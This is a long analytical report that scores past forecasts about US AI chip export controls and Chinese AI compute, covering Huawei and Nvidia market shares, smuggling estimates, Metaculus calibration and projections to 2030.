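In an October 2022 paper for CSIS, Allen laid out critics' argument that the controls would backfire. Nvidia then had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, by one brokerage's estimate. Chinese designers couldn't win customers because their chips were worse, and they couldn't improve their chips because they had too few customers to pay for development. Software made winning customers even harder, because programmers write AI software with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a customer who leaves it has to solve many hard problems that CUDA already solves.

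A ban on Nvidia's best chips could break this circle. Chinese buyers would have to buy Chinese chips, their money would pay for better ones, and their engineers would help fix the software. The critics accepted that Chinese data-centre companies would suffer in the short term, but thought China would gain in the long term.

Allen called this reasoning sound, but only as an objection to a ban on chips alone, which was all Washington had disclosed by September 2022. The October package also restricted the design and manufacture of chips, and a protected market does little to help a company that can't get its chips made.

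The dispute therefore depends on whether Huawei has lacked customers or supply, and since 2025 it has mostly lacked supply. Patel and colleagues expected memory to limit its production in 2026, and by November of that year buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. A company that already sells everything it can make doesn't produce more just because it gains another customer. The extra demand can pay for new factories, so the critics may yet be right, but through 2026 Allen's reply has held up better than their argument. That is partly luck, because Washington didn't restrict the foreign memory Huawei relied on until December 2024.

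### "Failing" in September 2023

The best-known forecast of failure came from SemiAnalysis, where Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that it was "abundantly clear that the export controls are failing". They pointed to Huawei's new 7-nanometre phone chip, China's continuing imports of chipmaking machines, and its purchases of A800s and H800s. Unlike most optimists about the controls, they gave dates and numbers.

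| Claim | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Several Chinese firms can train a model better than GPT-4 in 2024 | ByteDance's largest run probably exceeded GPT-4's, and DeepSeek's V3 was clearly a better model | Right |
| China has over 1 million Nvidia chips of at least A100 class by the end of 2024 | About 600,000, excluding H20s | Too high |
| SMIC can easily reach 30,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres | An estimated 45,000 by the end of 2025, including finer chips | Right |
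| Chinese firms make A100-class chips at SMIC in significant volumes by September 2025 | Huawei's chips were fast enough, but the known ones contained TSMC dies; SMIC's volumes probably came in 2026 | Probably a few months early |
| Huawei and SMIC have a true 5-nanometre chip in 2025 or 2026, if restrictions don't change | SMIC's densest process in mass production falls 13 percent short of the forecasters' own definition | Narrow miss, but the restrictions did change |

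The figure of 600,000 is the sum of about 200,000 A100s from before the controls, 237,000 A800s and H800s, and 169,000 smuggled chips. Including H20s would take the total past a million, but an H20 does less than half as much arithmetic as an A100. BIS stopped A800 and H800 sales a month after the forecast. If sales had continued at the same rate until the end of 2024, they would have added about 275,000 chips, and the forecast would have been much more accurate.

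Patel and colleagues set the threshold for 5-nanometre chips at 130 million transistors per square millimetre. Epoch AI gives 113 million for SMIC's best process in mass production and 137 million for its next process.

The forecast was right about SMIC's capacity but drew too much from it. At 30,000 wafers a month and a 50 percent yield, Patel and colleagues calculated, SMIC could make over 10 million dies a year of the size used in the H100. Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025, mostly or entirely from foreign dies. The forecasters had also relied on hearsay that put SMIC's defect rate at about 0.14 per square centimetre. At that rate, the yield for the 910C's 6.65-square-centimetre dies would be

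e^(−0.14 × 6.65) ≈ 39%

Later estimates for Ascend dies range from 5 to 30 percent. But the biggest change was in memory, which no rule restricted when Patel and colleagues wrote.

In their article, they argued for much tougher controls. They listed more than a dozen further restrictions, including on lithography machines and their maintenance, and said the United States and its allies could stop the Chinese chip industry "in its tracks". Washington adopted some measures of this kind. A warning that helps to change a policy can look wrong later even if it described the old policy accurately, so the two misses in the table are weak evidence that they misjudged the 2022 rules.

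### Can software beat a hardware limit?

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, argued more broadly that limiting China's hardware had proved "unreliable" as a strategy, because Chinese companies still obtained controlled chips and could make up for weaker ones with better software.

Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released in November 2024 and said it had trained on H20s, which were then legal. Gupta and colleagues checked this against Tencent's published code, which used a communication library that works only on Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and a method of direct data transfer that Nvidia reserves for data-centre chips. These features rule out AMD and gaming chips, but not the banned H100. The only evidence that Tencent used H20s is its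 own statement, and it had good reason to name a legal chip.

Even if Tencent did use H20s, the example shows less than the paper claims. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its arithmetic speed is only about 15 percent of the H100's. At equal efficiency, Tencent would have needed almost seven H20s to replace each H100. The software that helped Tencent, such as Microsoft's DeepSpeed, was also available to American companies. And the paper called Tencent's model state of the art after comparing it only with other downloadable models, such as Llama 3.1, and not with the best American ones.

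The paper implied that Chinese companies would keep producing strong models under hardware limits, and they have. DeepSeek released V3 a month later, and Chinese models have stayed within about a year of American ones. But Tencent itself said in November 2026 that losing access to chips would hurt Chinese companies, which suggests that software can't fully replace hardware.

### Is China "right behind us"?

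Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for years that the controls were backfiring. Blablová and Rahman quote him as saying in 2025, "China is right behind us. We're very, very close." This exaggerated a real trend in the speed of individual chips. Huawei's 910C had about a third of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best chip, whereas in 2018 Chinese chips had been about a tenth as fast as Western ones. Memory bandwidth had been growing by 24 percent a year in Chinese chips and 13 percent elsewhere.

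The gap in arithmetic speed has since widened again, and Nvidia's B300 is about five times as fast as the Ascend 950 at 8-bit arithmetic. Huang's claim holds up better for running models than for training them. If the 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers the same memory bandwidth per dollar as a $40,000 B300. But Huawei is not "very close" to Nvidia in total output, since it will make less than 4 percent as much compute in 2026.

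Huang also claimed that the controls had strengthened Chinese chipmakers. In May 2025 he called China a $50 billion market that was "effectively closed to US industry", according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He told Congress in December 2026 that restricting American suppliers could give Huawei a protected market in which to grow and set technical standards, and compared this to American mistakes over 5G.

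Huang had an enormous commercial interest in saying so. China once provided up to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026) that no American had argued harder for selling AI chips there. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him at a hearing of boosting Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Opponents of these sales have interests too. Dario Amodei, who opposes selling powerful chips to China, runs Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers. The best way to judge Huang's claim is to look at sales figures that don't come from him.

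### Has Huawei overtaken Nvidia in China?

Huawei had not overtaken Nvidia in China by mid-2026, measured by number of chips. The research firm IDC gave Nvidia 55 percent of the Chinese market in 2025 and Huawei nearly 20 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports a much smaller lead for the first half of 2026. Eric Xu, who heads Huawei, has said that its Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's there, but ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) notes that Huawei relied on its own data and acknowledged that Nvidia's share was hard to establish.

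Xu may be right if the measure is compute. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in that half-year, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026). Combined with IDC's market shares, that figure implies Huawei shipped about 560,000. At Epoch AI's average of 0.58 H100e per chip, Huawei's shipments come to roughly 325,000 H100e. Nvidia's would come to 102,000 H100e if all were H20s and 678,000 if all were H200s, so Nvidia would lead only if at least 39 percent were H200s. That's unlikely, since licensed H200 sales to China were less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to late July.

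Huawei was therefore probably the largest source of new AI compute sold legally in China. But if smugglers kept up their estimated 2025 pace, they brought in another 240,000 H100e of Nvidia chips in those six months, which would put Nvidia about level with Huawei.

Huawei owes most of its gain in share to Nvidia's retreat. If Nvidia had shipped as many chips as a year earlier and all other shipments had been what they were, Huawei would have had 22 percent of the market instead of 28. Still, Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. The forecast is based on existing orders, so it is more than an ambition, but $12 billion is only about a quarter of the $50 billion that Huang said the Chinese market was worth.

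Other Chinese designers are growing too. Levi Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) reports that domestic chips have passed half of the Chinese market. Nvidia's lead in frontier training points to the weakest part of the backfire argument so far, which is software. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how developers have begun to adapt models to Chinese chips, and an open-source project now lists support for running DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Ascend systems. But Huawei has won customers for inference, which is easier than training. ByteDance and Tencent had said they planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

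### The shortages of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, BIS announced that data centres outside the United States would need a licence to provide Chinese customers with significant computing power. This closed off rentals that earlier rules had allowed. Chinese companies reported trouble within days. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the training of Tencent's next models.

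*Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Alibaba might scale back its long-term plans for data centres, and that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would serve ByteDance. It also quotes an analyst who expected start-ups such as Moonshot to suffer most, because they would have to rent chips from larger rivals.

These warnings were about the future, and a listed company has good reason to warn its investors early. Alibaba's AI cloud and computing revenue had just grown 53 percent in a year. Still, the warnings are some evidence that hardware limits matter. If Chinese chips or better software could easily replace rented chips, which supplied about 30 percent of Chinese firms' AI compute, the rule wouldn't have alarmed anyone.

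The same article also reports that SMIC was running at 98 percent of its capacity, but SMIC makes many kinds of chips and could be nearly full for reasons unrelated to AI. Tao Mingyang's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, puts SMIC's capacity at the equivalent of 1.12 million eight-inch wafers a month. The 4,600 larger wafers a month that Huawei's Ascend 950s might need equal about 10,000 of these, or 1 percent of SMIC's capacity.

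The critics had predicted short-term harm, so the shortages don't refute their argument that the controls would backfire. The shortages may even contribute to the backfire. Tao quotes a Chinese analyst who expected a long halt in Nvidia's shipments to speed up the move to domestic chips. Another analyst conceded in state media that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time".

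### China without the controls

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from about 95 percent in 2022 to 34 percent in the first half of 2026. The controls' contribution to that 61-point fall depends on what Nvidia's share would have been without them, which nobody can observe. They account for 36 points if Beijing's push for self-reliance would have cut the share to 70 percent anyway, but only six if it would have cut it to 40 percent.

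Beijing's push began before the controls. A 2017 national AI plan listed hardware among China's weak points, and Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019. But Nvidia still dominated the market five years after the plan, which suggests that Beijing's policy needed the controls to succeed. Earlier US sanctions, however, had forced Huawei's chip design arm out of the market for several years, so Nvidia's 95 percent share was also partly a result of American policy. Without any sanctions, Huawei might have taken some of that share much sooner.

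Evidence from the period since mid-2025 points more towards Beijing as the cause of Nvidia's decline in China. Washington loosened its rules, first for the H20 and later for the H200, yet Nvidia's share kept falling. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that by the time Trump agreed to H200 sales, Beijing had switched to encouraging domestic chips. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong. In its quarterly filing, Nvidia blames Chinese restrictions for its failure to sell all the H200s it had licences for. If Chinese buyers had preferred Huawei's chips, Beijing wouldn't have needed to stop them from importing Nvidia's.

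Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project and favours open trade, mentions Beijing's policy but blames Washington. He argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that cutting Chinese companies off from the best chips helps Beijing achieve the self-sufficiency it wants. His argument could hold even for Beijing's own restrictions, if Beijing imposed them because American supply had become unreliable. Internal Chinese documents explaining those decisions would be the most direct evidence, but outsiders are unlikely to see them soon.

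Other evidence would be easier to get. Researchers could compare AI chips with types of chip that the United States never restricted. If Chinese suppliers gained ground just as fast in both, Beijing's policy would be a more likely cause than the controls. Researchers could also compare state-owned buyers, which are under the most pressure to buy Chinese chips, with private companies. If private companies switched to Huawei when a US rule took effect but not when Beijing issued guidance, that would suggest the controls caused the switch. Sales in third countries would be a weaker test of whether Huawei had become competitive, because US rules make it legally risky to use Huawei's AI chips anywhere.

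Even without this evidence, we can put an upper limit on the backfire. Suppose the controls caused all of Huawei's 2026 output, and that it would otherwise have made no AI chips. China would then have gained 880,000 H100e that year. Before the controls, Chinese customers bought roughly 10 to 20 percent of Nvidia's A100s, and the same share of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 2.3 to 4.6 million H100e. Even a single large H200 deal would have provided more compute than Huawei's output. McGuire estimated that 3 million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. So far, the controls have almost certainly deprived China of more compute than they have given it, and the critics' case now depends on what Huawei can build later.

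## How did forecasts with stated probabilities score?

Forecasts with stated probabilities did fairly well, but there are too few of them to show that anyone is good at predicting Chinese AI compute. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus did better than chance on the yes-or-no questions whose answers are known. Erich Grunewald's 90% interval for the compute China would acquire in 2026 probably contains the true total, although he was badly wrong about where that compute would come from.

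### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time. The Brier score measures accuracy on each question as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance to each of ten events, and eight of them happen. Those eight score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 each, and the other two score (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 each. The average is

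(8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16

This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but someone who knew which two events would not happen could have scored 0. If only five of the ten events had happened, the forecaster would have averaged 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 scored by always saying 50 percent.

For intervals, width matters as well as calibration, because anyone can capture the truth by making an interval absurdly wide.

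### The Metaculus tournament

Metaculus combines its users' answers into a single community forecast. Its tournament *Chinese AI Chips* (2023) opened on December 6, 2023 to support research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank behind the 2023 smuggling forecast. The tournament has 27 questions and no prize money, and it runs until 2033.

Grunewald developed the questions and, with Phenicie, wrote a primer for the forecasters, *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (2023). It explains how factories make AI chips, which foreign tools China depends on, and how they chose the 18 questions it lists. Each question had to be informative about China's ability to make AI chips at scale, overlap little with the others, and have a clear answer.

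The questions are therefore mostly about things that are easy to check, such as stock listings, market shares and machines on sale. None of the 18 is about how many AI chips China will make or how much compute it will own. None is about high-bandwidth memory, although the primer describes it and it later became Huawei's tightest constraint. A forecaster could have scored perfectly on these questions and still known little about China's compute in 2026.

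A second round in January 2024 added broader questions about Chinese AI. Four of these have known answers and recoverable forecasts:

| Question | Community forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Chinese AI model before 2027 | 81% | Yes | 0.036 |
| Large Chinese order of US or allied AI chips before 2027 | 50% | Yes | 0.250 |
| Chinese frontier model trained on US cloud compute before 2025 | 15% | No | 0.023 |
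| US restricts Chinese developers' access to US cloud compute before 2025 | 1% | No | 0.000 |

The average score is 0.077, which is good, but two of the questions were easy. Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) resolved only five weeks after it opened. The US did not restrict Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres until November 2026, nearly two years after the last question's deadline.

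The scores also depend on when the forecasts are read, since forecasters can keep updating them. Earlier, Metaculus showed only 33 percent for the large chip order and 24 percent for the use of US cloud compute. With those two numbers, the average score rises to 0.14. On the chip order, the Metaculus community scored −11.3 on the site's own scale, where a constant forecast of 50 percent scores zero. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, so the forecasters' doubts look odd unless they doubted that a single large order would become public.

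In December 2024, Metaculus gave the Chinese chip designer Moore Threads a 44 percent chance of being publicly traded before 2028, and its rival Biren a 37 percent chance. Moore Threads listed in Shanghai a year later, and Biren listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Adding these two forecasts to the original four worsens the average score to 0.17.

The tournament also asked what share of Nvidia's revenue would come from China in each quarter of its 2025 financial year, which covers most of 2024. For one quarter, the median forecast on Metaculus was 13.9 percent, with half of the probability between 9.8 and 18.4 percent. The outcome was 9.6 percent, just below that range. Forecasts can't be recovered for the other three quarters, for two questions about SMIC's wafer shipments and revenue in 2024, which had eight forecasters each, or for several other questions whose deadlines have passed.

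Metaculus had asked a more relevant question in May 2023, outside the tournament: when would a Chinese developer first train a model with at least 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute? The median forecast was July 3, 2024, with half of the probability between February 29 and November 5. Metaculus resolved the question as May 28, 2024, inside that range. But Zhipu had released GLM-4 that January, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took almost six times the threshold compute. If so, China passed the threshold before that range began, and the forecast did well only because the evidence came out late.

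### Questions without an answer yet

The best-known open question is about extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The forecasts below are the latest recoverable, mostly from 2025, and may have changed since.

| Question | Community forecast |
|---|---|
| Chinese company markets an EUV machine before 2033 | 80–85% |
| Chinese factory uses EUV in volume production before 2033 | 90% |
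| Chinese-made immersion lithography machine, the type SMIC now imports, in volume production before 2028 | 80% |
| Chinese factory reaches volume production at 5, 3 or 2 nanometres before 2030 | 99%, 90% and 47% |
| Chinese chip manufacturer has 20% of the world market before 2033 | 70% |
| Google or Amazon buys AI chips made in China before 2028 | 12% and 11% |
| Chinese frontier model trained mainly on Chinese chips before 2027 | 71% |
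| Chinese company places a large order for domestic AI chips before 2027 | 99.9% |

The Metaculus question *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (2023) has a lower probability than the question about using EUV in production. This makes sense only if a Chinese factory might use a machine that nobody openly sells, or obtain a foreign one.

The wording of some of the other questions could decide how they resolve. Grunewald and Phenicie warn that names such as "5 nanometres" no longer correspond to any physical dimension of a chip, and SMIC's best process already comes close to one definition of the 5-nanometre generation. *Will a Chinese firm make a large order of domestic AI chips before 2027?* requires an order of more than 20,000 chips designed and fabricated in China. Huawei's 2025 chips might not qualify, because the known ones contain dies from TSMC.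 The Ascend 950 is a much better candidate because its dies come mostly from SMIC.

Two of these questions close at the end of December 2026. Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips. If that is true and the model counts as frontier, it could settle the question about training.

### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

Before the summer of 2026, Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents that year, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% to be legally imported H200s, 25% Huawei chips made in China and 10% smuggled chips. The rest would be Ascend chips illegally manufactured abroad for Huawei through intermediaries. He left out rented chips.

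The parts are easier to test when converted to H100e. Grunewald wrote that 320,000 B300-equivalents could train about six models the size of Grok 4 at once. That fits IFP's conversion factor of 3.79, which makes the total about 1.2 million H100e, or six times the 200,000 chips in xAI's first Colossus. On that basis, he expected about 728,000 H200s.

Far fewer H200s reached China. In July, Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that exports so far were "trivial" (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter to late July was $89.0 billion (Estrada 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from...*). Licensed H200 sales to China were under 1 percent of that, or less than $890 million. IFP reports that Chinese buyers pay about $27,000 per chip, which implies fewer than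 33,000 chips.

Nvidia sold another $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the following quarter, or about 89,000 chips at the same price. It then stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The two quarters add up to around 120,000 chips at most. Even if they had sold for $20,000 each, the total would be 165,000, less than a quarter of the forecast.

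Some of these chips may not have reached the mainland. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company could buy up to 100,000 under its US licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each. A reasonable range for the mainland is therefore 30,000 to 120,000.

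The score could be very different if the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong count. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes that figure to two unnamed people. Grunewald and Phenicie's primer defined China to include Hong Kong, and 600,000 chips would be more than four-fifths of the forecast. But at $27,000 each, they would cost about $16 billion, several times what Nvidia reported in licensed sales to China. Nvidia may still have owned most of them or recorded the sales elsewhere, or the figure may be wrong. Chinese companies couldn't use the chips while they were in a warehouse, so they did not add to China's working compute.

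| Source of chips | Forecast (H100e) | Evidence by December 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal H200s | 728,000 | 30,000–120,000 on the mainland |
| Huawei chips made in China | 303,000 | 880,000, Epoch AI's estimate |
| Smuggled chips | 121,000 | 480,000 if the estimated 2025 pace continued |
| Ascends made abroad | 61,000 | No estimate |
| Slower Nvidia chips on legal sale | Not mentioned | About 100,000 in the first half, if as fast as H20s |
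| Total | 1.2 million (0.57–2.3 million) | About 1.5 million |

### Right total, wrong parts

Based on the evidence, the total was about 400,000 B300-equivalents, 25 percent above Grunewald's central estimate and well within his interval. He expected about 600,000 to 700,000 more H100e from H200s than reached the mainland. But he seems to have underestimated Huawei by almost 600,000 H100e and smuggling by about 360,000, which together outweighed his overestimate of H200s.

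His interval probably holds even if these estimates are far off. If Huawei made only half of what Epoch AI estimates and smuggling was as low as Grunewald expected, the total would still be about 180,000 B300-equivalents. The total could exceed his upper limit if the chips in Hong Kong counted and Nvidia delivered enough of its slower chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are legal to export. If each is as fast as an H20, the full order would add 450,000 H100e, but it isn't clear how many cards arrived in 2026.

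Some of the offsetting was predictable, since buyers turn to smugglers when legal chips are scarce. By late October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. A forecaster can therefore be more confident about the total supply of chips than about the supply from any one route.

Huawei's contribution was mostly luck, because its output depended on supply. Grunewald expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit the number of Ascend chips, but Huawei partly avoided this by using slower memory in the 950PR. That wrong assumption happened to cancel out another about Beijing's willingness to admit H200s.

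The interval was also easy to hit because its top is four times its bottom. Assuming that Huawei's output and smuggling would stay at their estimated 2025 levels, and ignoring everything else, gives about 275,000 B300-equivalents, which is also inside the interval. The breakdown was wrong, and it mattered more than the total to anyone deciding whether to license H200s.

### What a small sample can establish

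The average score for the Metaculus forecasts depends heavily on one outcome. If China had produced no frontier model before 2027, the 81 percent forecast would have scored 0.66. The average of the original four would then have risen from 0.077 to 0.23, only slightly better than always forecasting 50 percent.

The questions are also not independent. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), which the community put at 83 percent, resolved "yes" on May 28, 2024, the same day as the question about training compute. The same news may have settled both, and counting them as two separate successes would exaggerate the evidence of skill.

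Intervals have the same problem. If a forecaster's 90% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time, three in a row will all hold about one time in five, and ten in a row about one time in 165. Grunewald's 2026 interval is a single case, and the 2023 interval for smuggling by Grunewald and Aird either just held or just missed.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, describes a Metaculus review of a larger sample, all 152 AI questions that had resolved by then. The site's community forecasts did significantly better than chance on these questions, but worse than on its questions overall. This is a reason to take its forecasts about Chinese chips seriously, though most of the 152 questions presumably had nothing to do with export controls.

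It takes far fewer cases to show overconfidence than to show skill, because if even one event that a forecaster called nearly impossible happens, that is strong evidence of overconfidence. None of the recovered Metaculus forecasts failed that badly. The worst Brier score in this field may be Grunewald and Aird's. They gave a 20 percent chance that smugglers would move more than 25,000 chips in 2025 under their assumptions. If those assumptions held, the forecast scores 0.64, but events with a 20 percent chance happen one time in five.

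## How far can projections to 2030 be trusted?

Projections to 2030 are fairly reliable about who will be ahead, but much less reliable about the size of the gap. Huawei will almost certainly still make much less AI compute than Nvidia, and an error as large as the one in 2025 wouldn't change that unless Nvidia's growth also slowed sharply. China's total compute also depends on what Washington and Beijing allow, and its largest training run depends on how many chips one developer can gather.

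### From memory wafers to H100e

Epoch AI built the most detailed current model. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarizes it and concludes that Huawei will "almost certainly not" close the gap by 2030. The model starts with HBM because Epoch AI assumes that memory will limit Huawei's output through 2028. It uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

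Epoch AI gives Huawei 65 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2028, down from 75 percent in 2026, because other Chinese designers will compete for it. It also gives Huawei everything made by XMC, a smaller memory maker that it assumes will produce a tenth as much as CXMT. Since a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, the chips of 2028 will use wafers started between August 2027 and July 2028, or roughly 60,000 a month at CXMT. Huawei's share, with XMC's output, is about 45,000 a month, or 540,000 a year. A rough reconstruction of the remaining steps is

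540,000 wafers × 500 GB per wafer ≈ 270 million GB

270 million GB ÷ 270 GB per H100e ≈ 1 million H100e

The figure of 270 million gigabytes comes from a scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times its domestic supply of HBM, at $15 per gigabyte and a total cost of over $40 billion. The figure of 500 gigabytes per wafer follows from that and already allows for defective memory. Doubling either the number of wafers or the yield would double the result.

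Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Nvidia would then produce the equivalent of nearly 100 million H100s, about a hundred times Huawei's output. The ratio was almost 200 in 2026, when Nvidia had 73 times as much memory but got only 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. The forecast therefore has China's memory shortage easing while its chips fall further behind. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, Nvidia produces more than 20 times as much compute as Huawei.

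The forecast of 1 million H100e covers only chips with Chinese HBM, which account for 121,000 of the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates for 2026. Huawei will probably have used up its foreign stockpile by 2028, but it could still smuggle memory or use the slower kind, as it did in the 950PR. The "1 percent of Nvidia" figure is therefore not an estimate of Huawei's likely share in 2028, because it leaves out the sources that supplied most of its compute in 2026. Even the smuggling scenario, which Epoch AI calls implausibly large, would bring Huawei to only about 11 million H100e.

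Nvidia's figure is also uncertain, because it depends on how much memory each Rubin Ultra chip will have. That amount has fallen from 1 terabyte in early reports to as little as 192 gigabytes in later ones. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. At 192, the same total memory would be enough for a third more chips, if Nvidia could get enough logic dies for them.

McGuire's projection gives a similar ratio. On his aggressive assumptions, Huawei makes 4 million Ascend 950s in 2027, or about 2 million H100e, and still falls to 2 percent of Nvidia's compute. That implies roughly 100 million H100e for Nvidia, a level that Epoch AI expects a year later. The ratios in the two projections are much closer than the output figures for either company.

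### The scenario for 2030

Epoch AI's calculation for 2030 is much rougher. Epoch assumes that by the end of that year Chinese factories will start 2 million DRAM wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million in some estimates, and use 30 percent of them for HBM. The resulting 600,000 HBM wafers a month would be 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. In this optimistic scenario, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030.

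More memory accounts for only part of the increase. HBM wafers would grow about 5.5-fold between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030, but Huawei's yearly output would grow at least twelvefold. Better yields and faster chips would have to account for the rest, at least another factor of two. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will make only the Ascend 980 in 2030 and that this chip will have eight times the 4-bit speed of the 950. Huawei hasn't published the 980's specifications.

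Huawei's plans also keep changing. Epoch AI's full report describes a fourfold gain in speed over the two generations after the 950. Somala and Bye, writing after Huawei presented an accelerated plan in September 2026, describe a sevenfold gain. Part of the improvement comes from optimising the chips for less precise arithmetic, which may do little for their 8-bit speed, the basis for H100e.

### The AI 2027 forecast and its critics

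An older projection has already been partly tested. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated the compute behind AI 2027, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress published in April 2025. He expected chip efficiency to grow 1.35-fold a year and chip production 1.65-fold. Together, these give growth of about 2.25-fold a year, enough to take the world's stock from 10 million H100e in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

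His forecast of global AI compute has held up well. He projected 18 million H100-equivalents (H100e) for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated about 20 million. His projection of 40 million for the end of 2026 will probably prove too low, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to add 23 million in 2026.

His forecasts of training runs were much too high. He projected that a run finishing in February 2026 would use 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the highest public estimate for Grok 4. Evidently, someone can forecast the world's chips well and still be wrong about what developers will do with them.

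Dean expected China to keep about 12 percent of the world's compute, helped by smuggling and poor enforcement, and to combine it in a single national effort. With his world total of 100 million H100 equivalents, China would have 12 million. It had about 2 million within its borders at the end of 2025 and acquired roughly 1.5 million more in 2026, so it would need another 8.5 million in 2027, nearly six times as many as in 2026. Rented chips would make up little of the difference. Dean almost certainly overestimated China's share, unless his world total is also far too high.

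Critics had accused Dean of underestimating China. In *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a forum discussion of a Huawei system that links 384 chips, one participant complained that the forecast "basically completely ignores China" in its section on chip production. One of the forecasters replied that it did cover Chinese production, smuggling and legal imports. He said the Huawei system was about half as cost-efficient as what American companies could buy, and that those companies were investing four to five times as much. The critic was right that the forecast should have explained more about China's factories, which got only a few lines. But a fuller treatment should have lowered Dean's figure for China, because those factories couldn't yet make the memory that AI chips need.

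### Projections in which China gains ground

Some forecasters expect China's share to grow. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li 2026), a Global Times story, reports a forecast by Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who put China's current share at 21 percent and America's at 46 percent. These figures seem to cover computing in general, so they aren't comparable with estimates of AI compute alone.

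China's official count of AI compute is easier to check. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026), a Russian account of a South China Morning Post story, reports 2,185 exaFLOP per second for June 2026 and more than 2,450 for July. The June figure is 2.8 times that of a year earlier and equals about 2.2 million H100 equivalents if the precision is 16-bit. China plans to quadruple its capacity by 2030, which would bring it to between 9 and 10 million H100 equivalents if the target counts from summer 2026.

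That plan is hard to reconcile with Wu's forecast. If Chinese capacity quadruples while its share rises from 21 to 30 percent, the world's capacity can grow only 2.8-fold:

4 × (21 ÷ 30) = 2.8

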